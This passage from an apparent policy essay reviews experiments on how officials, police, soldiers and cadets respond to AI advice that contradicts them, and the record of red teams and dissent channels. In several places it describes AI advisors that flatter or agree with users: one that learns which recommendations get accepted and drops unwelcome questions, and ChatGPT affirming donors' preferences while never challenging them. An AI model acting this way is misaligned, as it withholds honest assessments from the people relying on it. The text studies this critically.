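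An AI advisor could also look for the version of a proposal that an organization would most easily accept. For Dyson's idea, that might have been a three-month trial with two squadrons, which Harris could have approved without admitting that anyone was wrong. For Butt's findings, it might have been a request for better navigation equipment. But an advisor that had learned which recommendations its users accept could have recommended the equipment to Portal and never raised the question of how many bombers Britain needed.

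## Do officials follow AI advice that contradicts them? The experiments

The dissenters in those cases were all people, so the cases cannot show whether officials would react differently to a machine, but experiments can. In the most useful experiments, a person forms a view, receives advice that contradicts it and then decides. The researchers compare these decisions with those made when the advice agrees with the person's view, or when it comes from a human.

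### Police officers, civil servants and hotline staff

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment from the spring of 2021 in which 124 Dutch police officers used a mock AI system that predicted how offenders would flee a crime scene. The researchers modeled the system on one that the Dutch police were developing. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose between two places to wait for the suspects. The AI recommended one of the two at random. The researchers had interviewed other officers beforehand to learn which place experienced police would favor. For example, people who rob cash machines usually escape by highway, so advice to wait near the highway agreed with police instinct, and advice to wait elsewhere contradicted it.

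Across 294 decisions, officers rated their trust in the advice at about 5.3 on a seven-point scale when it agreed with police instinct and 4.9 when it did not. Giving some officers a one-sentence reason for the recommendation made no clear difference. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow AI advice that confirms what they already think, and that even good explanations will not overturn their professional judgment.

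This conclusion is stronger than the data support. The officers were fairly trusting even of advice that went against police instinct, since their average rating of 4.9 was above the middle of the scale. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following the advice by about 28 percent. If officers would otherwise have split evenly, a gap of 0.4 points would change the share who followed the advice from 50 to about 52 percent, though contradiction may also affect decisions in ways unrelated to trust. The finding on explanations is uncertain too, because the data are compatible with an explanation adding as much as 0.4 points of trust, about the same as agreement did. The officers also did not pick a place before they saw the AI's choice, so some of them may have agreed with advice that the researchers counted as unwelcome.

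Selten and colleagues were following up three studies that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran in the Netherlands. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to accept it from an algorithm than from a human expert. The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants accepted a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

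The third study, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful, or they may already have been more careful than the earlier participants, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

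These decisions were all hypothetical, but a software fault in Pennsylvania let researchers study real ones. In 2016 Allegheny County gave the staff of its child welfare hotline a computer-generated score, from 1 to 20, for the risk to the children in each case. Staff listened to the caller, looked at the score and decided whether to open an investigation. The county later discovered that the software had been reading some records as zeros, which made some of the scores wrong.

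In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared decisions on the wrong scores with decisions on the right ones. The staff took the tool seriously, and their decisions matched its assessments more closely after it was introduced. But they departed from the wrong scores more often than from the right ones, and in particular they avoided overlooking children whose risk the software had understated. This was probably because they had information from the caller that the software lacked. Many of the errors were mild, so the study is weaker evidence of how staff would handle a badly wrong score.

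The staff did worse in cases where the software rated a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more. They needed a supervisor's approval to close these cases without an investigation, and they showed a slight tendency to follow the software when it was wrong. This is rare evidence of what people do when disagreeing with a machine also means going to a superior.

Fogliato and colleagues also describe a 2012 study of judges in Maryland, who sometimes received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offenses, the judges became more lenient when a recommendation was mistakenly low, but they tended to discount mistakenly high ones. Looking only at the low recommendations would have suggested that the judges were too trusting.

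### Cadets and soldiers

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the experiment that shaped research on automation bias in national security. The participants were members of the public, 9,000 adults surveyed in 2022 in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias leveled off among those who knew more. Most people had not yet used a chatbot at the time, so the findings on how the public treats AI may be out of date.

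Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person identified ten aircraft from the shape of the wings and tail. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described its source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

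When the aircraft was clearly visible and the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, skill in the practice rounds, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the source was supposedly well tested, but whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. An armed force would want its officers to treat advice much as these cadets did.

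Kahn and colleagues also reported a great deal of algorithm aversion. By their count, people rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the rounds analyzed, with almost no difference between cadets and the public. That figure is probably much too high. The AI was right only about half the time, so it would mean that cadets refused almost 90 percent of the correct advice they received, even though they had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly without help. The analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, so a cadet who had the right answer, heard the AI confirm it and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. If 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and 44 percent of these came with AI advice, there were about 519 rounds with advice in total, and the analysis covers 516.

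The comparison between cadets and the public has other weaknesses. The two surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT came out between them. Cadets are also students, and none of them had built a career on a particular way of identifying aircraft.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, covers a larger and more experienced group: 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a close copy of a real AI system for recommending targets in two experiments. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion and led them to consider the recommendations more thoughtfully. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second displayed three pieces of source data for each strike.

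Explanations worked on Israeli soldiers but had no clear effect on Dutch police, perhaps because the soldiers saw source data they could check, while the police saw one sentence they could only believe or disbelieve. The Israeli study was also much larger, so it could detect smaller effects.

In the Israeli experiments, turning down the AI's recommendation meant not striking, which is usually the cautious choice. An AI that advised against a strike the officer wanted might get a different reception. Another reader of Schneier's post contrasted the results with press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza had approved the recommendations of a real system, Lavender, in as little as 20 seconds. The reader wondered whether the soldiers in the experiments had behaved differently because researchers were studying them. Kahn and colleagues think the initial reports were probably mistaken, and that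 the way the army used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an operator who approved a weak recommendation may have been following the rules, and teaching operators to be more skeptical would not change those rules.

The most senior officers in this research gave opinions about AI but did not receive advice from it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey that asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI systems with different features. The officers trusted AI more in strategic decisions when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when humans kept some control and when it was subject to international oversight. Many of them will advise generals or become generals, but the survey does not show what they would do if AI advice contradicted their plan.

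### Contradicting a firm belief

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans photographs of faces in 160 rounds. In each round, participants estimated how likely it was that the person was over 21, learned whether an AI had classified the person as over 21, and could then revise their estimate. When the AI contradicted them, people who had been nearly certain revised their estimates more than people who had been unsure. When the AI confirmed what people were already nearly certain of, they hardly revised their estimates. If people resisted contradiction mainly because they felt certain, the most certain participants should have revised least when contradicted.

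Under probability theory, people should not normally respond this way. Suppose the AI is right 75 percent of the time and judges a person to be over 21. Someone who had put the chance of that at 50 percent should raise it to 75, while someone who had put it at 1 percent should raise it only to about 3. Participants who were nearly certain may have taken the contradiction as a sign that they had overlooked something.

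That would be good news for an AI advisor with an unwelcome message, but the result may be an artifact of the slider participants used to give their estimates. A slider at 1 percent can hardly move except upward, and some people probably put it there carelessly. Being certain of a stranger's age is also a much weaker commitment than a general's faith in a doctrine.

People may welcome opposition more if it appeals to something they care about. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, followed by eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. In one dilemma, a person might have to choose between a promotion and time with their children. If that person valued family most, the first advisor would recommend choosing time with the children for the children's sake.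 The second would recommend the same choice because it left the person free for a better job later. The third would recommend the promotion because the money would help the family.

Participants chose the third kind of advisor, which shared their reasons but reached the opposite conclusion, 40 percent of the time, 8 to 10 percentage points more often than either of the others. A commander who cares most about protecting soldiers might likewise listen more to an AI that opposed an attack because of the risk to soldiers than to one that cited the cost of ammunition.

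But the participants were choosing whom to ask and did not have to follow the advice. When Park and colleagues described new tasks, the preference for this advisor weakened. The share of people who wanted none of the three rose from 12 percent when they would only consult the AI to 38 percent when it would act for them. The researchers also used the questionnaire to infer which choice each person would favor, and some participants may have favored the other one.

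### Learning which advice to trust

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people gradually come to trust an AI advisor that keeps giving good advice, and lose trust in one that keeps giving bad advice, only if they learn how the advice turned out. In four experiments, participants answered 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Before the last question, the advisor had always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

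When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without this feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the one that was always right 38 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust tended to start high and fall only when participants saw mistakes, rather than build up slowly as the AI proved reliable.

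The researchers had chosen hard questions. In a preliminary test, students got only 47 percent right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against. When participants were very confident in their first answer, the AI did persuade them more often if it argued for the correct answer. Experts might therefore spot bad advice better than these participants did. But a headquarters faces many questions on which nobody is an expert, such as what an enemy leader will do next, and it may wait months to learn the answer.

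Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation with an AI persuaded people far more than a one-line statement of its answer. An AI's objection may therefore be much less persuasive if a staff officer reduces it to a line on a briefing slide. Of the tactics they examined, flattery was most closely associated with success, which is a problem for anyone hoping to build an advisor that is both honest and persuasive.

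### Whether it helps to be a machine

The evidence is mixed on whether the same advice carries more weight when it comes from an AI than from a human. It should, if institutions will listen to an AI where they ignore a human dissenter. In the last of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants went along with an AI 83 percent of the time and with a human advisor 65 percent. A record of good advice also helped the AI more than it helped the human. But the West Point cadets and the participants in the Dutch studies of teachers treated the two much the same, and the Israeli soldiers preferred human analysts.

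The stakes may explain part of this. People lost nothing by trusting an AI on a physics puzzle, whereas the Israeli soldiers were deciding whether to risk civilian lives, and their aversion was strongest when that risk was high. If the stakes are the reason, an AI advisor would have its biggest advantage on routine matters and lose it on the decisions where dissent is most valuable. But the studies differ in many other ways, including the participants' nationality, the type of AI and whether the advisor could argue its case.

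People can also think highly of an AI's advice without acting on it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. But those who had talked to the AI gave an average of £26, compared with £28 for those who had talked to a person and £30 for those who had talked to nobody. These differences could easily be chance, though with only about 140 people in each group, the study could also have missed a real difference of a few pounds.

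This experiment doesn't show that people ignore an AI that opposes them, because the AI almost never opposed anyone. It affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors, and challenged it outright in none. When the researchers put the same decision directly to the AI, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £37, almost exactly what human advisors suggested. So the AI gave a contrary answer when asked directly, but not when talking to someone with a preference of their own. A ministry that tested a model by asking it questions in isolation could easily overestimate how often it would disagree with a minister. Conlon and Schwardmann found that even an agreeable AI can change minds, but in their study it did so by supplying arguments people had missed,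 and these donors may have had little to learn.

### How all three biases can be real

Researchers have variously found that people trust machines too much, too little, or only when it suits them. An officer who follows the AI when they have no opinion, and otherwise sticks to their own, could produce all three results. Suppose this officer has to make 100 yes-or-no decisions and has an opinion on half of them. The AI's advice and the officer's opinions are each right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

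| Officer's opinion | AI's advice | Number of decisions | What the officer does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right | 40 | Follows the AI | Correct |
| None | Wrong | 10 | Follows the AI | Mistake |
| Right | Right | 32 | Keeps the opinion | Correct |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | Rejects the advice | Correct |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | Rejects the advice | Mistake |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Keeps the opinion | Mistake |

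A researcher who gave the officer only unfamiliar problems would see the officer follow bad advice 10 times, which is automation bias if the officer could have spotted the errors by checking. A researcher who looked only at cases where the AI contradicted the officer would see the officer reject good advice 8 times and might report algorithm aversion. A third, who compared responses to advice that did and did not fit the officer's opinion, would find that the officer accepted all the advice that fit and none that did not, and would report selective adherence.

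The officer rejected good advice from the AI 8 times and bad advice 8 times. Calling this algorithm aversion would be unfair, because following the AI in all 16 cases would have led to just as many mistakes. Researchers cannot diagnose algorithm aversion without knowing how accurate both the advice and the person are.

Real people are less rigid than this officer. The experiments suggest that confidence and expertise matter because people who have no basis for an opinion, as with the hard physics questions, have little choice but to follow advice. Expertise can help people judge advice, but relying on a general rule is riskier than relying on facts about the case. The hotline staff had good reason to reject the software's score because they had information about the particular family that the software lacked. The Dutch police knew a general rule, that robbers take the highway, which the AI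 might have taken into account already. Doctrine is mostly made up of general rules, so an officer has a better reason to reject an AI's advice when it conflicts with a scout's report than when it conflicts with the manual.

People with strong expectations can also override a machine under extreme stress. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew trusted their own mistaken judgment instead. Yet Fogliato and colleagues report that time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance on machines. Both could be true if pressure makes people accept whatever is easiest to believe, whether that is the machine's answer or their own fear of an attack. In an earlier paper of the same title (2020), the hotline researchers suggest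 that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which bias will dominate.

People who see an algorithm repeat a mistake rely on it less. Letting them adjust the algorithm a little can counteract this, according to research that Fogliato and colleagues summarize. A long run of good advice makes people rely on an algorithm more. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation errors with consistently very accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An AI advisor that was nearly always right might therefore get its dissent accepted, but its rare mistakes would be more likely to go unnoticed.

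The effect of accountability depends on what people have to answer for. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that accountability reduces automation bias, presumably because people who expect to explain a decision check it more carefully. But the hotline staff, who needed approval to close a high-risk case, leaned slightly toward the software. A military officer who must justify every departure from doctrine has a reason to reject an AI that contradicts doctrine. If the same officer had to explain every override of the AI in writing, he or she might follow it too often.

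### What the experiments leave out

Almost none of these studies tests what happens when advice contradicts an organization's doctrine and is given to a group with a hierarchy. Most participants decided alone, and the AI usually contradicted a hunch about something like an aircraft or a face. The Dutch police came closest to having a doctrine, because they shared a professional rule about how robbers escape, but no officer had to defend that rule in front of colleagues or tell a chief that the rule was wrong.

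Social pressure within a group could make AI dissent less effective. If a colonel has already announced a plan, a captain who finds the AI's objection convincing may stay silent, and the other captains may take this as agreement with the plan. Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust AI because they see others trusting it, and expects this social pressure to be powerful in armed forces, where leaders set the norms. If a commander jokes about the software at the first briefing, the staff may stop reporting its output.

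But a group could also make AI dissent more effective. In a staff of six, only one person has to take the objection seriously and pursue it, perhaps an officer who already had doubts. Experiments on individuals cannot show which of these effects is stronger.

Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with teams on what happens when an organization's procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than it deserves. A similar experiment could test whether staffs respond differently to warnings that challenge doctrine. Researchers would give staffs of six officers the same planning problem and have each commander announce a preferred plan. An AI would then warn every staff that the plan would fail, blaming a point of doctrine in half the cases and a supply estimate in the other half, with equally strong evidence for each. The researchers would record whether the staff passed the warning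 on and whether the commander changed the plan. Giving the same warnings to further staffs through a human officer would show whether warnings are more likely to be heeded when they come from an AI.

This would take many officers, because each staff produces only one decision. Suppose 40 percent of commanders would change the plan if warned about a supply estimate and 20 percent if warned about doctrine. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 80 staffs for each kind of warning, or 960 officers in total, before adding any human advisors. The Israeli experiments had more than twice as many participants, but they were surveys, which are much quicker than planning exercises. The cheapest approach would be to add the AI's warnings to exercises that staff colleges already run.

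## Do formal channels for dissent work? The record of red teams and devil's advocates

Some institutions have tried to ensure that dissent is heard by formally assigning certain people to contradict their colleagues, or by giving everyone a protected way to contradict a superior. Most of these arrangements followed a disaster, and several have run for decades, so there is now a record to judge them by.

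### The Army's red team school

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders reviewed the assumptions in their plans. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, lists some that had failed. Planners had overestimated Iraq's security forces and had not foreseen that removing members of Saddam Hussein's party from public jobs could feed an insurgency.

The Army responded by founding a school for red teams, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Gerber dates the school to 2004, while the U.S. Army (2014) gives 2006. The Army describes the school's mandate as helping students escape the influence of Western military thought. Students learned to look for their own biases and to question a plan's assumptions. In one technique, which Oren (2026) describes in *Maximize Your Returns*, they consider how each side in a conflict sees itself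 and how it sees the other. Graduates received a code in their personnel records that marked them as qualified for red team posts.

Within a decade, many of the combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that run American military operations, had adopted red teaming. Joint doctrine later recommended it too, but by then support was fading. In 2020 the Army decided to end its red-teaming school's $2.5 million in funding, starting in October 2021. The school's director said that the Army and the whole Defense Department would lose the ability to train red teams, according to Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020), a blog post from a company in the same business.

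The sum was 1 percent of what the Millennium Challenge exercise had cost, so the Army is unlikely to have closed the school mainly to save money. Critics quoted by Coffee or Die saw the closure as part of a shift toward preparing for high-tech war with Russia or China. One of them, a former Special Forces commander, compared it to the Army's decision after Vietnam never to fight another counterinsurgency. Gerber thinks deadlines, tight resources and a dislike of being challenged all contributed.

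Many commands kept "red cells", which play the enemy, but gave up the teams that did the different job of examining their own side's reasoning. Suppose a plan depends on an ally holding a certain city. A red cell can attack the plan skillfully and still never ask whether the ally will fight, because the rules of the war game already stipulate that it will.

Current doctrine contains little about the second job. Oren, an Army Reserve officer, counted the references to red teams in each service's planning manuals. The Army's manual mentions them 10 times in more than 400 pages, the Marine Corps' equivalent mentions them 61 times, and the Air Force's gives them two paragraphs, in which they represent the enemy. Word counts are a crude measure, but the Army also has few positions for trained red team members. In September 2024 it had 235, including those in the National Guard and Reserve, in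 a force of nearly a million soldiers.

Oren wants the Army to reopen the school and put red teams in units as small as a battalion, but there is little evidence that this would improve plans. Oren's two examples of success are the 1989 invasion of Panama, as a retired general remembers it, and the 1944 deception that misled Germany about the Normandy landings. Both predate the school. They show skill in understanding an enemy, which commanders usually welcome, but neither shows someone persuading a commander that the plan was wrong.

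### Central Command in 2013

Gerber served on the red team at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East and Afghanistan, in 2012 and 2013. The team doubted two assumptions behind the command's plans: that Afghan forces would keep the Taliban from retaking Afghanistan after the international military mission ended, and that the Syrian civil war would soon bring down President Bashar al-Assad.

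It was clearly right about Assad, who stayed in power until December 2024. Its doubts about Afghanistan took longer to come true. With American help, the Afghan government outlasted the mission by more than six years, then fell in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving. Gerber chose these examples knowing how they had turned out, so they cannot show how often the team was right.

The planners acknowledged that both alternatives were possible. But they had no process for writing a formal contingency plan unless somebody ordered one, no incentive to complicate a job that was already hard, and no obligation to show the alternatives to the decision-makers. So the staff never passed the advice on, though nobody there had rejected it.

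The planners had a reasonable case. If a plan rests on ten independent assumptions, each 90 percent likely to be true, there is only a 35 percent chance that all ten hold, so at least one will probably fail. But writing a separate plan for each possible failure would mean ten more plans, and no staff has time for that. Gerber suggests a less time-consuming approach, in which planners recheck the main assumptions every time they update a plan and use forecasts to warn them when one is starting to fail. With this approach, a headquarters in 2013 could have put off writing a second plan for Syria. It would only have needed to agree on what would show that Assad was surviving and when to check for it.

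### A rule for intelligence analysts

Gerber also wants commanders to hear the red team's findings routinely, and planners to record their reasons for rejecting any of them. The proposal is modeled on Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis. Gerber says a 2015 revision required analysts to identify their main assumptions, present credible alternatives and document why they rejected those alternatives.

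*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, tells analysts to identify plausible alternative hypotheses and assess their assumptions, their likelihood and the signs that would make them more or less probable. It also tells analysts to state their most important assumptions and what would follow if these were wrong. It does not require them to record why they rejected an alternative. The directive binds only analysts, so a minister or general can ignore a well-argued alternative in a report without explaining why.

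An analyst who thinks a report is biased or politicized can complain through their own agency and then to an ombuds. The ombuds works independently and in confidence, and can counsel, arbitrate, make recommendations and open an inquiry, but the directive gives them no power to change a report.

Standards like these can also turn into a checklist. Burgman, Marcoci and Vercammen (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, point out that the directive assumes that reviewers can apply the standards consistently and that the standards capture good reasoning. If either assumption is wrong, an analyst could earn full marks by adding a paragraph headed "alternatives" to every report without changing the conclusion.

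### A devil's advocate before October 7

Israeli military intelligence has had an official devil's advocate unit for about half a century. It created the unit after the Agranat Commission investigated why the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973 had taken the country by surprise. The unit's name, Ipcha Mistabra, roughly means "the opposite is more likely" in Aramaic. Its job is to contest the prevailing view in military intelligence, which in September 2023 was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza.

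The head of the unit contradicted this four times in the three weeks before Hamas attacked on October 7, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a television report. He sent written notes on September 21 and 26, and spoke at an annual strategic assessment on September 26 and at a debate before the head of military intelligence the next day. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was making progress toward normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. This account comes from a letter he wrote in December, when he had good reason to stress his own foresight. But he gave dates and wrote that the notes had gone to all the decision makers in the army and government, many of whom could have contradicted him.

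The unit therefore did what the Agranat Commission had wanted. It correctly questioned the central belief and told the people in charge. It may have failed because it no longer had any standing. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, writes that the army had cut the number of officers in the unit and lowered its commander's rank, and that the unit had lost its relevance by the time of the attack. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* (2024) says the unit had a handful of people and calls the prevailing view of Hamas an article of faith among senior officials.

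*Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that political leaders' worldviews and priorities explain whether they challenge, discount or ignore a warning, and that studies of surprise attacks have neglected this. If this is correct, a larger unit under a general might also have failed.

The warning also had limits. According to the letter, the officer gave strategic reasons to expect a confrontation soon, but no date or method of attack. Someone who took it seriously could have moved more troops to the border, but would not have known to prepare for thousands of fighters breaking through the fence. The unit's existence may also have done some harm, if leaders felt surer of their view of Hamas because they knew someone had the job of challenging that view.

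### Assigned dissent and sincere dissent

Laboratory research gives another reason why an official devil's advocate might be easy to ignore, but it also includes evidence that devil's advocacy can improve decisions. Charles Schwenk's *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990) combined the results of earlier experiments in which people made decisions using an expert's plan. Some received only the plan, while others also received either a critique of it (devil's advocacy) or a rival plan built on opposite assumptions (dialectical inquiry). People who had read a critique made better decisions than those who had only the plan. The evidence for rival plans was weaker.

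So a critique can help even when its author was assigned to criticize. But the people in these experiments had not written the plan, and they would not have to explain to a superior why they had dropped it.

*Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which the researchers had openly assigned a member to argue for that view. The sincere dissenters stimulated more and better ideas than the devil's advocates did, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned position. In a related experiment, listening to a devil's advocate led people to think of further arguments for the opinion they already held, while listening to a sincere dissenter led to more original thought.

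That fits the Israeli case well. The officer seems to have believed his warning, but his post required him to disagree, so his readers could not easily tell whether he meant it or was only doing his job.

They would even have had a logical reason to discount it. Suppose an attack is coming in one month out of fifty, and a devil's advocate writes a memo every month arguing that it is coming now. A reader who sees the memo should still put the chance of an attack at 2 percent, because the memo arrives whether or not an attack is coming. Now suppose an ordinary analyst, with no duty to disagree, raises the alarm in 60 percent of the months when an attack is coming and 5 percent of the others. After that alarm, the chance is about 20 percent. A reader can learn from the devil's advocate only by studying the arguments, but busy people often look first at who is objecting and how often.

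An AI instructed to disagree is a pure devil's advocate. It will argue against a good plan as readily as a bad one, so its objection gives the commander no evidence about the plan's quality, though its arguments may still be useful in the way Schwenk found. An AI that objects when asked for a neutral assessment is closer to a sincere dissenter, because its objection depends on how it judged the plan.

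An AI's dissent may not affect a group as a sincere person's does. Nemeth suspects that sincere dissenters make people think partly because they show courage in standing alone, and an AI doesn't take the risk that a person takes by doing so. Her experiments used only human dissenters, so the question remains open. Researchers could test it by giving groups the same objection from an AI and telling half the groups that somebody had instructed the AI to object.

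### The State Department's Dissent Channel

While a red team gives a few people the duty to dissent, the US State Department gives nearly all its American staff the right to. It recognized this right in February 1971, during the Vietnam War, and in April 1972 it created the Dissent Channel, which carries messages straight to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff. The written rules, set out in the State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), are strong. The planning staff must immediately send copies to the secretary and other senior officials, acknowledge the message within two working days and normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. Supervisors may not mention the message unfavorably in a performance review, and anyone who retaliates faces discipline.

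Diplomats seldom use the State Department's Dissent Channel. Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel* counts 404 messages in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record 33 in 1977. Low use is hard to interpret. After diplomats sent only five messages in a year of the Reagan administration, the department's head of personnel suggested that the decline might be a sign of success, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*. Many officers said they were afraid to use the channel. Both explanations can be true, since a special channel is unnecessary for people who can argue freely with their boss and may seem too risky to the rest.

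Berndt and Holzer, who both work for the department, say that dissents have prompted policy reviews and changed the timing of decisions, and that some influenced how leaders thought about a problem years later. The recent examples are classified, so outsiders cannot check them. Public evidence is less favorable. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of six federal agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that replies commonly fail to address a dissent's merits and may just repeat existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who challenged the American embassy's political strategy in Iraq, heard long afterward that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks."

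POGO describes one apparent success, from 2013, when David Holmes complained that overlapping responsibilities for Afghanistan and Pakistan were hindering American diplomacy. His message reached the secretary and led the department to reconsider how it had divided the work. Holmes was criticizing an arrangement that got in the way of the department's own aims, whereas Cassidy was questioning a wartime strategy the government had committed to.

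Even a strong rule depends on leaders who want to keep it. In 2025 a group of officials sent a dissent message opposing the dismantling of USAID, the US foreign aid agency. The message prompted congressional inquiries, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), but the government dismantled the agency anyway, and one of the officials who wrote it says the Secretary of State publicly denied it existed. In *Trust is Gone* (2026), a survey by the diplomats' union AFSA with 1,061 responses, some diplomats said their reports now had to fit Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. The union opposes the administration's changes, and its unhappiest members may have been the most likely to respond. Still, if embassies stop reporting unwelcome facts, a dissent channel is of little use to the secretary, because dissents rely on those facts.

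### What the more effective channels have

Reformers usually think first of giving dissenters access to the top, but access alone has achieved little. The Israeli officer and the State Department's dissenters both had it. Dissent can still fail for lack of access, as it did at Central Command, where the commander might have been interested in the alternatives but never had to see them.

A duty to reply appears to matter more, if the reply has to settle the question. When the State Department designed its dissent channel in 1971, the chair of an association of younger officers objected that nothing in the procedures required anyone to act on a dissent. POGO finds that channels that must resolve dissent are much more likely to produce visible changes than channels that only report it to leaders.

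The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants, has had a channel of the second kind since 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island. A panel of at least three people, from outside the chain of command where possible, investigates the dissent. One member is supposed to come from a list the dissenter supplies. The panel writes a report, a senior official decides, and an employee who loses can appeal. In 2019 an employee appealed after his objection about reactor fuel was turned down, and the agency changed its processes and thanked him. The Department of Energy goes a step further, because an official there who wants to depart from the panel's recommendation has to justify it and get a superior's approval.

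These agencies mostly deal with technical disputes, which a panel of engineers can often settle. But no panel could have told the State Department whether its strategy in Iraq was right. So the two kinds of channel probably differ partly because people bring them different kinds of questions.

No agency in POGO's review has shown that it can protect dissenters reliably. In 1978 a State Department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Australia, for using the Dissent Channel. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file, but he had already retired under pressure, and the ambassador stayed in office for another three years. At the nuclear regulator, a 2016 survey covered people who had used its main dissent channel, and every respondent reported some bad consequence, such as exclusion from meetings. Few people use the channel,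 and respondents reported what they believed rather than proven reprisals. Still, their colleagues will have heard the stories. The regulator lets dissenters stay anonymous by working through a surrogate, but this helps less when only one person in the building knows enough to have written the objection.

Members of the armed forces have even less to rely on. In 2019, two members of Congress tried and failed to create a protected channel for dissent on defense policy.

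Institutions can fix the timing of dissent more easily than they can protect dissenters. The nuclear regulator's main channel handles objections to final decisions, and between 2005 and 2013 most cases took 200 to 300 days. In 2006 the regulator added a simpler process for objecting to draft decisions. From 2010 to 2018, staff used the new process almost 15 times a year and the main channel about three times. People may be more willing to object when nobody has to reverse a decision in public.

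NASA usually puts a disputed decision on hold while the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's case. Two disputes that a NASA safety manager helped settle took between four and seven months, far too long for most military decisions. But a NASA manager can go ahead despite a dissent by acknowledging the risk and accepting responsibility for it, which a military commander could do in a minute.

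The best-known recent use of the Dissent Channel shows how much depends on timing. In mid-July 2021, 23 officials at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government might soon collapse and asked for faster evacuation of Afghans who had worked for the United States. They used the channel because they felt that colleagues had dismissed their earlier warnings as alarmist, as Atwood reported in *US diplomats sent cable warning of potential catastrophe in Afghanistan last month*. The department replied within days and acted on some of the requests, but did not quickly carry out some others. It announced an airlift the day after the message arrived, which suggests that planning had already begun. The Taliban took Kabul on August 15. A reply that took the full 30 working days, the shorter of the department's normal deadlines, would have arrived after the embassy had closed.

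## Designs that keep unwelcome AI advice in front of decision makers

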